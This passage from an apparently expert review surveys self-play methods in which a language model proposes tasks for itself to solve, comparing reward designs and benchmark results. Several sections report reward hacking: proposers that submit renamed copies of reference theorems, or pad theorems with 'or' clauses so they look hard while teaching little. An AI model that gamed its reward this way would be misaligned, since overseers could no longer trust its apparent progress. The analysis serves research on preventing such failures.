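Larger coder models gained more overall, but the extra gain was almost entirely in mathematics. Their coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, with no clear trend by size. The Llama model gained less than any of the Qwen models, and some of its reasoning worried the researchers.

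The improvement in mathematics is striking because all the training tasks were about code. Zhao and colleagues compare it with six models that other teams had trained on human-curated coding problems, which gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. This comparison slightly favors Absolute Zero because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same 7B coder model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 points is still much larger, but its final score of 39.1 is only slightly above the other Qwen version's starting score. Some of the gain may come from mathematics that was already in the coder model's training data.

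Some of the tests are also small. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so when the 7B coder model went from two correct answers to six, its score on that test, one of six, rose by 13.3 percentage points.

Absolute Zero's 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, higher than every model in the comparison that had trained on human-curated problems. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. But the two systems started from different versions of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same general 7B model as Open-Reasoner-Zero, it scored 46.8, behind Open-Reasoner-Zero but just ahead of SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from the same model and scored 46.3 after training on 8,500 problems. Absolute Zero can therefore roughly match training on human-made problems, but which approach scores higher depends partly on the starting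 model. Models trained on mathematics problems also remained better at mathematics, where the best of them scored 45.8.

Training two roles together reduces the need for human-made tasks, but these results don't show that it reduces computing, and the proposer adds computing time of its own. When *CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero's method on the 7B coder model, a training step took 163 seconds on eight graphics processors. Estimating how often the solver succeeds and working out the proposer's reward took 72 of those seconds, while updating the weights took 14.

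### Does training the proposer help?

The proposer might write useful tasks without being trained to. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in a version of Absolute Zero, starting from the general 7B model. The overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Training only the solver therefore achieved 5.6 of the 7.0 points that the full method gained.

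Other parts of the design mattered more. Training only on deduction tasks lowered the score from 46.8 to 43.3, and leaving out induction tasks lowered it to 43.8. The score also fell when the proposer was given a fixed instruction without earlier examples to differ from. Varying the tasks seems to have helped more than using the proposer's reward to adjust their difficulty.

Both roles use the same weights, so every update to the solver also changes the tasks that the proposer writes, even when only the solver is trained.

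CompassPlay takes up the problem that equally hard tasks can differ in value. It rewards the proposer for tasks that should improve the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. To judge this without actually training on each task, it uses gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error changes as each weight changes, so it also shows the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the error. If g is the gradient for a proposed task and g_ref is the gradient for the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference error by about

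η g · g_ref.

A task can have a large value here simply because its gradient is large, so CompassPlay uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

reward = g · g_ref / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Suppose a model has two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with gradient (6, 8) points in the same direction and gets a reward of 1. A task with gradient (4, −3) is at a right angle to the reference and gets 0, because a small step on it would hardly change the reference error. If the solver solves each task in two of eight attempts, Absolute Zero gives both the same reward, 0.75.

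The main experiment used the 7B coder model, with 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems, and all the training tasks were still programming tasks. The scores below are averaged over the last quarter of training and come from a different set of tests from the one Zhao and colleagues used.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
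| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training only the solver again produced most of the improvement. Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. CompassPlay's reward did better on both, but the evidence is weak because solver-only training was run once and each of the other two methods three times. CompassPlay's mathematics score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs, larger than its lead over Absolute Zero's reward.

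CompassPlay also takes longer per step because it computes the gradients. A full run used 95 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for 95 hours), compared with 71 using Absolute Zero's reward. After 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and after 40 it was behind on both. It also needs human-written problems, though only 32.

A second experiment used separate models as proposer and solver to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its proof served as the reference. The proposer learned to return the same theorem with the names changed, since a copy's gradient is very similar to the reference's. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies. This is reward hacking, and checking the proofs couldn't prevent it because a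 renamed theorem is still true.

CompassPlay multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original theorem, which kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. It needed 2,787 GPU-hours to solve as many theorems as training with the 1 − s reward had solved after 4,652. But by the end of training the totals were almost the same, at 2,031 out of 3,323 for CompassPlay and 2,010 for the 1 − s reward. Each method had only one run, so the saving in computing is promising but uncertain.

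Another approach is to reward the proposer for the structure of the task. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes optimisation problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited materials. Existing optimisation software finds the best possible value, and the solver has to reach it from the description alone. The proposer gets a higher reward when the constraints share variables, so that the solver has to consider them together. Jiang and colleagues report that this worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate. However, this approach requires people to know in advance what makes a problem in their field instructive.

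### Writing whole environments

Predicting a program's output requires only one answer, but many useful tasks take several steps, each of which depends on what happened before. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the proposer write a complete environment for the solver as a Python program, with one model playing both roles. A simple environment might be a game that picks a secret five-letter word, marks the letters of each guess, and gives a reward of 1 if the solver finds the word within six tries.

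The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, which may suggest a strategy but must not reveal the answer. The solver plays the game several times with the hint and several times without it, and the difference in its average reward is

hint gap = average with the hint − average without it.

In one environment about audio, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a gap of 0.35. The gap is 0 if the solver always wins or always loses, with or without the hint. A hint about strategy is unlikely to help much with tedious arithmetic, so the gap can distinguish some tasks that have the same success rate.

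The proposer could still cheat by leaving an essential rule out of the game and putting it in the hint, but the rest of its reward makes this harder. The hint gap counts for 40% of the reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's success rate without the hint, with full marks when that rate is between 40% and 60%. To get full marks on this part, a proposer that left out a rule would need the solver to win about half its games without knowing the rule.

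Liu, Yu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on two fixed sets of environments. The same starting model wrote the first set before training began. People designed the second set, RLVE, which has 400 environments with adjustable difficulty. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

| Model | Before training | Environments written once by the model | RLVE | SPADE |
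|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Four of the eight tests are puzzles, which resemble the training games more than the other tests do. The 30B model improved by about 13 points on the puzzles and only 3 on the other four tests. It gained about one point on each of the two mathematics competitions among those four. In a separate experiment, the proposer wrote environments in which the solver had to use simulated software tools. The 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, which tests this kind of tool use, then rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

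Training the proposer made a much larger difference in SPADE than in Absolute Zero. SPADE's full system keeps a memory of earlier environments that the proposer can build on. Without this memory, the 30B model scored 53.2. When the researchers also stopped training the proposer, the score fell by 12.7 points to 40.5, almost 10 points below the untrained model. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer added 1.4 points.

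These are single runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the two systems. A whole environment can go wrong in many more ways than a short program, and it also includes the code that determines whether the solver has won. An untrained proposer may produce many games that are broken, unfair or far too easy. A stronger model can avoid some of this without further training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a fixed set of environments in advance, the solver reached 53.0.

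SPADE also depends on human writing. Each round, the proposer receives documents from a collection of 15,000 texts on mathematics and science. Without them, the model's best score during training was 53.5, and later in the run the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The games still ran and gave rewards, so a check that the code works couldn't have caught the repetition.

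### Giving credit for part of a task

On a long task, the solver may fail every attempt and so learn nothing, even if some attempts came much closer than others. Explorer-Zero addresses this by having the proposer do each task itself before setting it. The proposer explores an environment, declares a task and carries it out, saving the environment's state at the end and at useful points along the way.

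Suppose the proposer finds an apple in a simulated kitchen, washes it and puts it in the fridge. It might save the state after washing the apple as one checkpoint and the state after opening the fridge as another. The solver starts in the same kitchen with only a description of the task. It receives a reward of 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, it receives the share of checkpoints it reached, so washing the apple but never opening the fridge earns 0.5. Two failed attempts can therefore get different scores, and the model can learn from the difference.

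The proposer has shown that the final state is reachable, so it can't earn a reward with an impossible goal. But its description may still be wrong. If it wrote "put the apple in the fridge" after leaving the apple on the counter, a solver that followed the instruction would fail. The system checks that the objects in the description appear in the proposer's actions, but that check wouldn't catch this mistake.

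Liu, Belli and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, ALFWorld (a household described in text), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld (simulated phone and web applications). The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, according to each benchmark's own checks.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
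| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

R-Zero treats the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct, while Self-Challenging uses a fixed proposer that writes its own checking code. Explorer-Zero beat both in all three environments. In AppWorld, whose creators had spent five months making their data, it came within three points of a model trained on human-made tasks.

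Carrying out the task first and saving checkpoints both seem to help. In AppWorld, the score was 29.5 when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them and the most common result among the solver's attempts served as the right answer. The score rose to 45.8 when the proposer carried out its tasks first, and adding checkpoints raised it to 59.7. The checkpoints changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. But late in training, 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward with checkpoints, compared with 39% without them, which fits the idea that partial credit gave the solver more to learn from.

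The best results came from runs with 200 steps of self-play followed by 150 steps on human-made tasks. Some of their advantage may come from the longer training.

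## Does rising complexity mean rising ability?

Two agents that train each other often produce more complicated behaviour or tasks as training goes on, but this doesn't always make them more able. Simulated wrestlers, for example, became steady enough to stay standing in wind, which they had never encountered before. In theorem proving, however, one proposer learned to write long, tangled problems. The solver had more to practise on but proved fewer of the theorems that mattered than a solver given simpler problems.

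### Wrestling and hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes contests between simulated robots. In sumo, each robot tries to push the other out of a ring. A robot that can't stand learns little from losing, so the researchers first rewarded the robots for standing and for staying near the centre. They gradually reduced these rewards to zero, until only winning and losing counted.

Over thousands of rounds of matches, the robots learned moves and countermoves that nobody had designed the games to teach. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), the paper on these experiments, describes a game in which one robot has to get past another. The blocker learned to raise its hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In one sumo run, a robot learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

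A clever counter-move may work against only one opponent. OpenAI found that some agents had fitted their strategies so closely to one rival that they failed against new ones. The researchers then had each agent face several opponents, including older versions and agents from parallel training runs.

Researchers tested for a more general skill by removing a sumo agent's opponent and pushing the agent with simulated wind. It stayed upright, although it had never trained in wind and had no direct information about the force. Agents trained only to walk fell over immediately. Wrestling had taught the sumo agent something about balance, but this was a single case, and being pushed by wind is a lot like being shoved by an opponent. A walking agent that had practised against random shoves would have been a fairer comparison.

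Hide-and-seek produced a longer chain of strategies. The hiders' shelters gave the seekers a reason to use ramps, which then gave the hiders a reason to lock the ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) calls such changes phase shifts. It also warns that watching the agents will become impractical as a way to judge progress as environments grow, and proposes separate tests of navigation, construction and object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists).

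The long chain of strategies that agents learned in hide-and-seek brought only a modest gain in general ability. The researchers compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first trained on a reward for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster or reached a higher score on a number of the tests, but the differences were not drastic. The paper suggests that their skills were too entangled to reuse separately. For example, an agent might know how to move a box only as part of building a shelter.

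### Problems joined by "or"

A proposer can make a problem harder just by making it messy, whereas a wrestler can stay hard to beat only by wrestling well. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using the proof-checking language Lean. The solver's targets were 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level, that earlier provers had found difficult, and it attempted each one eight times per round.

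Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts three roles from the same 7B model:

- For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
- The solver attempts both the targets and the proposed theorems.
- The guide scores each proposed theorem for its relevance to the target and for clarity.

The solver and proposer have separate weights and both keep learning. The guide's weights stay fixed.

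The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. The difficulty score works like Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer (1 − s, or zero if the solver never succeeds), but the easiest 30% of the batch also get zero. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The total score can't fall below zero, and it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4.

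Suppose the solver proves each of two theorems in two of eight attempts, so both have a difficulty score of 0.75. Both also have a relevance of 4 and no redundant assumptions. The first has a simple conclusion, so the guide gives it a score of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and multiplying by the difficulty score gives 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. The second joins several unrelated claims with "or", so it gets nothing. Without the guide, both would earn the same reward.

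Bailey and colleagues also ran the method without the guide. After about four million generated answers, the proposer's theorems began to shift towards long conclusions full of alternatives. Eventually over 80% of its theorems had a conclusion with parts joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's.

Joining claims with "or" can make a statement harder to prove without adding much mathematics. A made-up example is the statement that, for every whole number n, either n is even, or n² = n + 1, or n(n + 1) is even. The third part is always true and easy to prove, but a solver may try to prove one of the others and fail. These failures make the statement look harder than its third part is.

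Without the guide, the solver had far more provable theorems to train on, but it proved fewer of the targets. The proposer had hacked its reward by finding problems that had the right difficulty but taught the solver little.

### How much the guide helped

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once the solver had proved it at least once. To estimate how many targets each method would eventually solve, they fitted the curve

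R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the number of answers generated so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the curve has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if R₀ were 40% and A were 66%, the curve would pass through 53% at C_mid.

The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The full method's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained the solver on the targets alone.

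The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling by refitting the curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data. The standard deviation was 1.1%. The lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is much larger than that, but the 1.6-point difference from adding the guide is only slightly larger. All the refits used data from the same run, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ. However, the version with the guide stayed ahead throughout training, and that result doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

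Even without the guide, self-play clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. The convoluted theorems came to dominate only late in the run, so the earlier, simpler theorems had probably already helped.

The guide's success at keeping out "or" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed it to do that. They had read the theorems from a long trial run, noted the flaws and instructed the guide to mark down theorems that had them. A proposer could still find a flaw that isn't on the list. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, since the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves.

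After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the target theorems than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. But the 7B model had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes along the way. The result shows that long practice can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, though it leaves open which model would do better on new ones.

Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 target theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. But the researchers picked these theorems because one run had failed on them, and a second run would probably have solved some too.

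### When the proposer or solver stops changing

Bailey and colleagues also tried not training the proposer, which is the simplest way to stop it from going wrong. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer wrote, so it had less and less useful practice. The frozen proposer still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than a trained proposer, even one without a guide.

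In another test, the proposer saw no targets and had no guide. It wrote many theorems that the solver found difficult but could sometimes prove. Their difficulty was unrelated to the targets, and the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver can also stall the loop. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its entropy fell quickly, meaning its answers became less varied. A solver that writes almost the same proof every time tends to succeed in all eight attempts or in none. Either result gives the proposer zero reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

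The main experiments avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it had proved in at most half of its attempts. The solver's entropy stayed stable, and the proposer could find theorems with a range of success rates.

### Structure and noise

The guide works from a list of known flaws. A more general approach is to ask how much a particular learner could absorb from a set of tasks. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play continues to work only if this amount keeps increasing.

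Their definition treats learning as compression. Let X be the training data and P a model that predicts it. The learner's size and computing time limit which models it can use. Among those, the best P is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1 / P(X)).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to record what the model fails to predict. For the best P, the first term is the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second is what looks like noise to this learner.

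In an example with invented figures, 1,000 tasks each give a list of numbers and ask for "even" or "odd". Recording all the answers without finding a pattern takes 1,000 bits.

| How the answer is determined | Bits for the pattern | Bits left over |
|---|---|---|
| It is always "even" | 5 | 0 |
| Remove duplicates, add up the rest and check whether the total is even | 200 | 0 |
| Apply a cryptographic hash (a function whose output looks random) and check whether the result is even | 0 | 1,000 |

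The first set is too easy to teach the solver much, while the second contains a procedure worth learning. A computer can produce and check the third set instantly, but the solver can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. A proposer whose reward is highest when half the attempts succeed would therefore get the maximum reward for the third set.

Which category a task falls into depends on the learner. A model too small to hold the 200-bit procedure can only guess on the second set as well, so those tasks look like noise. A larger model, or one with more time to reason, might find the pattern.

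To estimate learnable information, Liu, Qi and colleagues train a model on the tasks and add up how much its predictions improve:

Σ [log₂(1 / P_first(z)) − log₂(1 / P_trained(z))].

In this formula, z is each piece of text in the training data, P_first is the probability the model gives it on first seeing it, and P_trained is the probability after training. An answer whose probability rises from 1/2 to nearly 1 adds about one bit. An answer to a hash task should add nothing, unless the model memorises it. The researchers therefore also measure the error on held-out tasks and take their estimate from the point in training where the model and its remaining errors have the shortest combined description.

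### Do the experiments support the theory?

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three design principles. Proposing and checking should be easier than solving, and both should improve as the solver does. The model's size and reasoning time should grow during training. The system should also look for new information outside itself.

In their first experiment, three models wrote deduction, abduction and induction tasks like those in Absolute Zero, and models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights learned from them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information. Induction tasks, where the solver has to write the program, contained much more of it than the other two kinds. But as the learner got larger, the estimated amount of learnable information rose and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the largest models memorising the tasks instead of learning their structure.

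The second experiment ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3B model for nine rounds. These are the results for induction tasks:

| Round | Solver's reward | Learnable information (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.296 | 75.7 |
| 2 | −0.282 | 76.7 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 458.9 |
| 4 | −0.227 | 459.6 |
| 5 | −0.157 | 76.5 |
| 6 | −0.197 | 76.7 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 462.1 |
| 8 | −0.188 | 77.2 |
| 9 | −0.150 | 474.3 |

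The reward mostly rises while the learnable information jumps up and down. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that the reward can rise even when there is no progress. They may be right, but it is odd that the estimates of learnable information switch between about 76 and about 460, with nothing in between. The estimates for the other two kinds of task show similar jumps. The method may cause part of this, because a small change in the data could shift the point in training from which the estimate is taken.

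The rewards also suggest a problem that the estimates don't show. On abduction tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941 while the proposer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458, probably because the tasks had become too easy. The researchers say the solver's ability declined, but they don't give test scores for each round, so nobody can check whether learnable information rose and fell with ability.

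Neither experiment tests the three principles directly, because neither compared a run that applied one of them with a run that didn't. The second principle also fits poorly with the first experiment, in which the largest learners found less to learn. Other work supports the first and third principles better. The frozen proposer in Self-Guided Self-Play ran out of useful theorems. SPADE, whose proposer writes whole environments, scored lower when the proposer no longer received texts on mathematics and science.

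Another limit of the measure, which its proponents accept, is that learnable structure may be useless for the task at hand. A solver might get very good at theorems full of "or", which would count as learning even if it didn't help with a single target.

### New wording, same skill

A set of questions can look varied and still exercise the same few skills. R-Zero, in which the solver's most common answer counts as correct, penalises questions worded like others in the same batch to prevent repetition. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this penalty. It ignores earlier batches, so the proposer can return to old questions, and it compares only the wording of questions, not the skills they exercise.

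For example, three generated questions were slightly different wordings of the same problem, which was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels together. Another three were about finding the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and differed only in those numbers. A solver that can answer one question in either group can answer the other two in that group.

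GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed 71% of R-Zero's new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first and 84% later in training, even though R-Zero's repetition penalty fell, which suggested growing variety. These percentages are probably too high, because the judge was told to count questions that used the same technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. A match also becomes more likely as old questions accumulate. But under the same judge, R-Diverse's share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%.

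R-Diverse compares the methods that questions require. One model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with names such as "apples" replaced by plain variables. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the questions are. The penalty for resembling earlier questions is

½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25),

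where m is the similarity to the closest earlier question and a is the average similarity to all of them. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, so this would cut it at least in half.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
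| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

The smaller model lost nearly all its gains from R-Zero, while R-Diverse kept improving. R-Diverse's score for the 4B model fell to 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions, and to 50.5 when the comparison of methods was removed instead.

### Blocking words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Before each batch, their method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, the words and parts of words it builds text from. Because different words are missing each time, the proposer can't rely on one template, though it can work around any missing word.

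In a test with a version of R-Zero run without dropout, the proposer's questions changed sharply between the first and second rounds and then hardly at all. They also became easy. With the 8B model, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 71% to 92%. Training used only questions with agreement between 30% and 70%.

Two common measures did not reveal the stagnation. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording within a set, stayed flat, and so did the share of questions that differed clearly from all earlier ones. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, showed that variety had stopped growing, as did the estimate of learnable information.

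Two baking questions show how dropout changed what the proposer asked. Without dropout, it asked how many batches Sarah needs for 60 cookies if she has five trays that hold 12 each, which takes one step after working out the size of a batch. With dropout, it asked how many granola bars Sarah makes if she bakes 120 items, half of them sugar cookies, four-fifths of the rest oat cakes, and the others granola bars. To reach the answer, 12, the solver has to keep track of a remainder.

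For the 8B model, blocking 25% of the tokens raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. Much of the gain came from small competition tests, where results varied widely between runs. For the 4B model, blocking 15% raised the score from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5, even though the questions became more varied.

Dropout also made the proposer less accurate. By the last round, 32% of the 8B proposer's own answers were correct, compared with 38% without dropout. This matters because the solver in this version trained on those answers.

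The two studies disagree about how badly R-Zero fails. Li and colleagues found that the 4B model was almost back to its starting score after five rounds. In Dineen and colleagues' version, the 4B model was still eight points above its starting score, and the 8B model had gained almost nothing. The harm from a narrow set of questions therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

### Measuring what the tasks teach

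Training a fresh learner on a proposer's tasks can show whether they are useful. Dineen and colleagues took the questions from the last round of their 8B runs, with and without dropout, and used GPT-5-mini to keep only those with correct answers. They trained a new 4B model on each set. The model scored 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on the questions written without dropout and 41.3 after training on those written with it.

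This removes the effects of wrong answers and of the particular solver the proposer wrote the questions for, but it doesn't completely isolate variety. In a separate check on the 8B runs, dropout produced about twice as many correct questions in the right difficulty range, so quantity may have helped too.

Another way is to save the questions and solvers from every round and test the saved solvers on the saved questions. Li and colleagues did this for R-Diverse, using 200 questions per round and answers from GPT-4o. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

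| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver that the proposer trained against | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

The middle column stays near 50% and would look much the same if neither agent had improved. The untrained model does worse on later questions, so the questions got harder. The final solver beats the untrained model on every set, so the solver improved. With 200 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

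Saved questions still come from the pair, so the final solver may only have become good at the topics its partner generates most often. Ruling that out requires a fixed test from outside the pair. Scoring also matters, because if a theorem counts as solved after one success in 1,600 attempts, the total may include some proofs found by luck. Bailey and colleagues therefore also tracked how many targets the solver could prove within a single round of eight attempts, and this number rose steadily.

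Simple counts, such as the length of a problem or the number of times "or" appears in it, are easy to collect, but they help only once someone has noticed the flaw they measure. A more general warning sign is a growing supply of solvable practice problems without a matching rise in solved targets. This happened in the run without a guide as the proposer began writing problems with long strings of alternatives, and a team could have spotted it without reading any of the theorems.

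## What happens when nothing outside the pair checks the answers?

In the theorem-proving experiments, the proposer could write convoluted problems, but the solver got no reward for a false proof because Lean checked every proof. Many questions have no such checker, so some systems count the solver's most common answer as correct. This can raise test scores for a while, but when the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. In one such system, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. In another experiment, which also stopped filtering tasks, a model's accuracy fell from 14% to less than 1%.

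### How agreement strengthens an error

Suppose a solver answers the same question 16 times. Twelve attempts give the wrong answer, 14, and four give the right answer, 10. In one form of self-consistency reward, each attempt's reward is the fraction of all attempts that gave the same answer. Each wrong attempt therefore gets 12/16 = 0.75, and each right one gets 4/16 = 0.25.

The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Under GRPO, each wrong answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each right answer −1.73, so the update makes 14 more likely. Once all 16 attempts give 14, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer move the solver away from its mistake.

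Majority voting is a simpler version that gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. In this example, it produces the same advantages because GRPO rescales the rewards.

More votes don't help, because voting only finds the answer the solver gives most often. If the solver outputs 14 on three quarters of its attempts, 10 may occasionally win a vote among a few attempts, but it will almost never win among a thousand.

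Training without an outside check can still improve a test score. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the solver is right 60% of the time, and on the other four it is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If it tries each question once, it gets 4.8 right on average. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, it gets 6 right. Its score rises by a quarter without it learning to answer any new questions. It also stops giving the right answer to the other four, so more training of this kind on the same questions can't raise the score.

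### When two learners can correct each other

A second learner can help if it makes different mistakes. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell analysed this approach in 1998 and called it co-training. In their set-up, each example has two descriptions, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links that point to it, and each learner sees a different one. The learners start from a few examples that people have labelled, and then each labels new examples for the other.

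Blum and Mitchell's result mainly assumes that either description alone is enough to determine the right label, and that the two descriptions are independent of each other once the label is known. Under these conditions, two learners that start only somewhat better than chance can in principle become very accurate using unlabelled examples, provided they can learn despite random errors in the labels.

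Independence makes one learner's mistakes look random to the other. If unusual link text causes the first learner to mislabel pages that have nothing else in common, the second learner sees a few scattered wrong labels among many right ones and can average over them. If the same pages mislead both learners, the wrong labels form a pattern that the second learner will learn.

Suppose two learners each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the second learner copies the first on a random half of the questions, that figure falls to 86%. If it always copies, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

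Two copies of one language model come close to the last case. They learned from the same text and read the same question, so they tend to make the same mistakes, even though random sampling makes individual attempts differ. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) do not let the proposer mark the solver's answers. Their reason is that both roles start from the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

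### Voting on self-made questions

Chen and colleagues give their proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and it writes a question. The solver answers several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. The proposer earns 1 unless the answers all agree or all differ. For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests (small checks of a program's output) with each problem, and the solver's reward is instead the fraction of tests that its program passes.

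The table gives the percentage of test questions that 3B models answered correctly. The middle column comes from self-play that rewarded the format of the answer and did not use the majority vote.

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0 | – | 39.1 |

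The vote made a large difference in multiplication, where the model was already usually right. In linear equations, the format reward alone produced 11 points of the 16-point gain, so most of the gain may have little to do with better algebra.

The programming result depends on tests that the same model wrote. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) cites findings that such tests are often weak evidence, because models struggle to write tests that separate correct programs from ones with realistic faults. The Codeforces set also has only 123 problems, so the improvement is about nine more solved.

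A larger study, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applies voting to mathematics in general. It starts the proposer and the solver as separate copies of one model and repeats these steps:

1. **Train the proposer.** The solver answers each proposed question ten times. If v is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns 1 − 2|v − ½|, less a penalty for repetitive wording.
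2. **Choose the questions.** The proposer writes 8,000 questions. Those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree go into training.
3. **Train the solver.** It practises on these questions with the majority-vote reward.

The formula for the proposer has the same shape as the difficulty reward in Explorer-Zero, but here v measures only agreement, not confirmed success.

The second step removes questions so confusing that the vote means little. It also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the vote is probably most reliable. The solver therefore practises on questions for which its own labels are less certain than they were for this second group.

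The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests. Absolute Zero, which checks its tasks by running code, is there for comparison.

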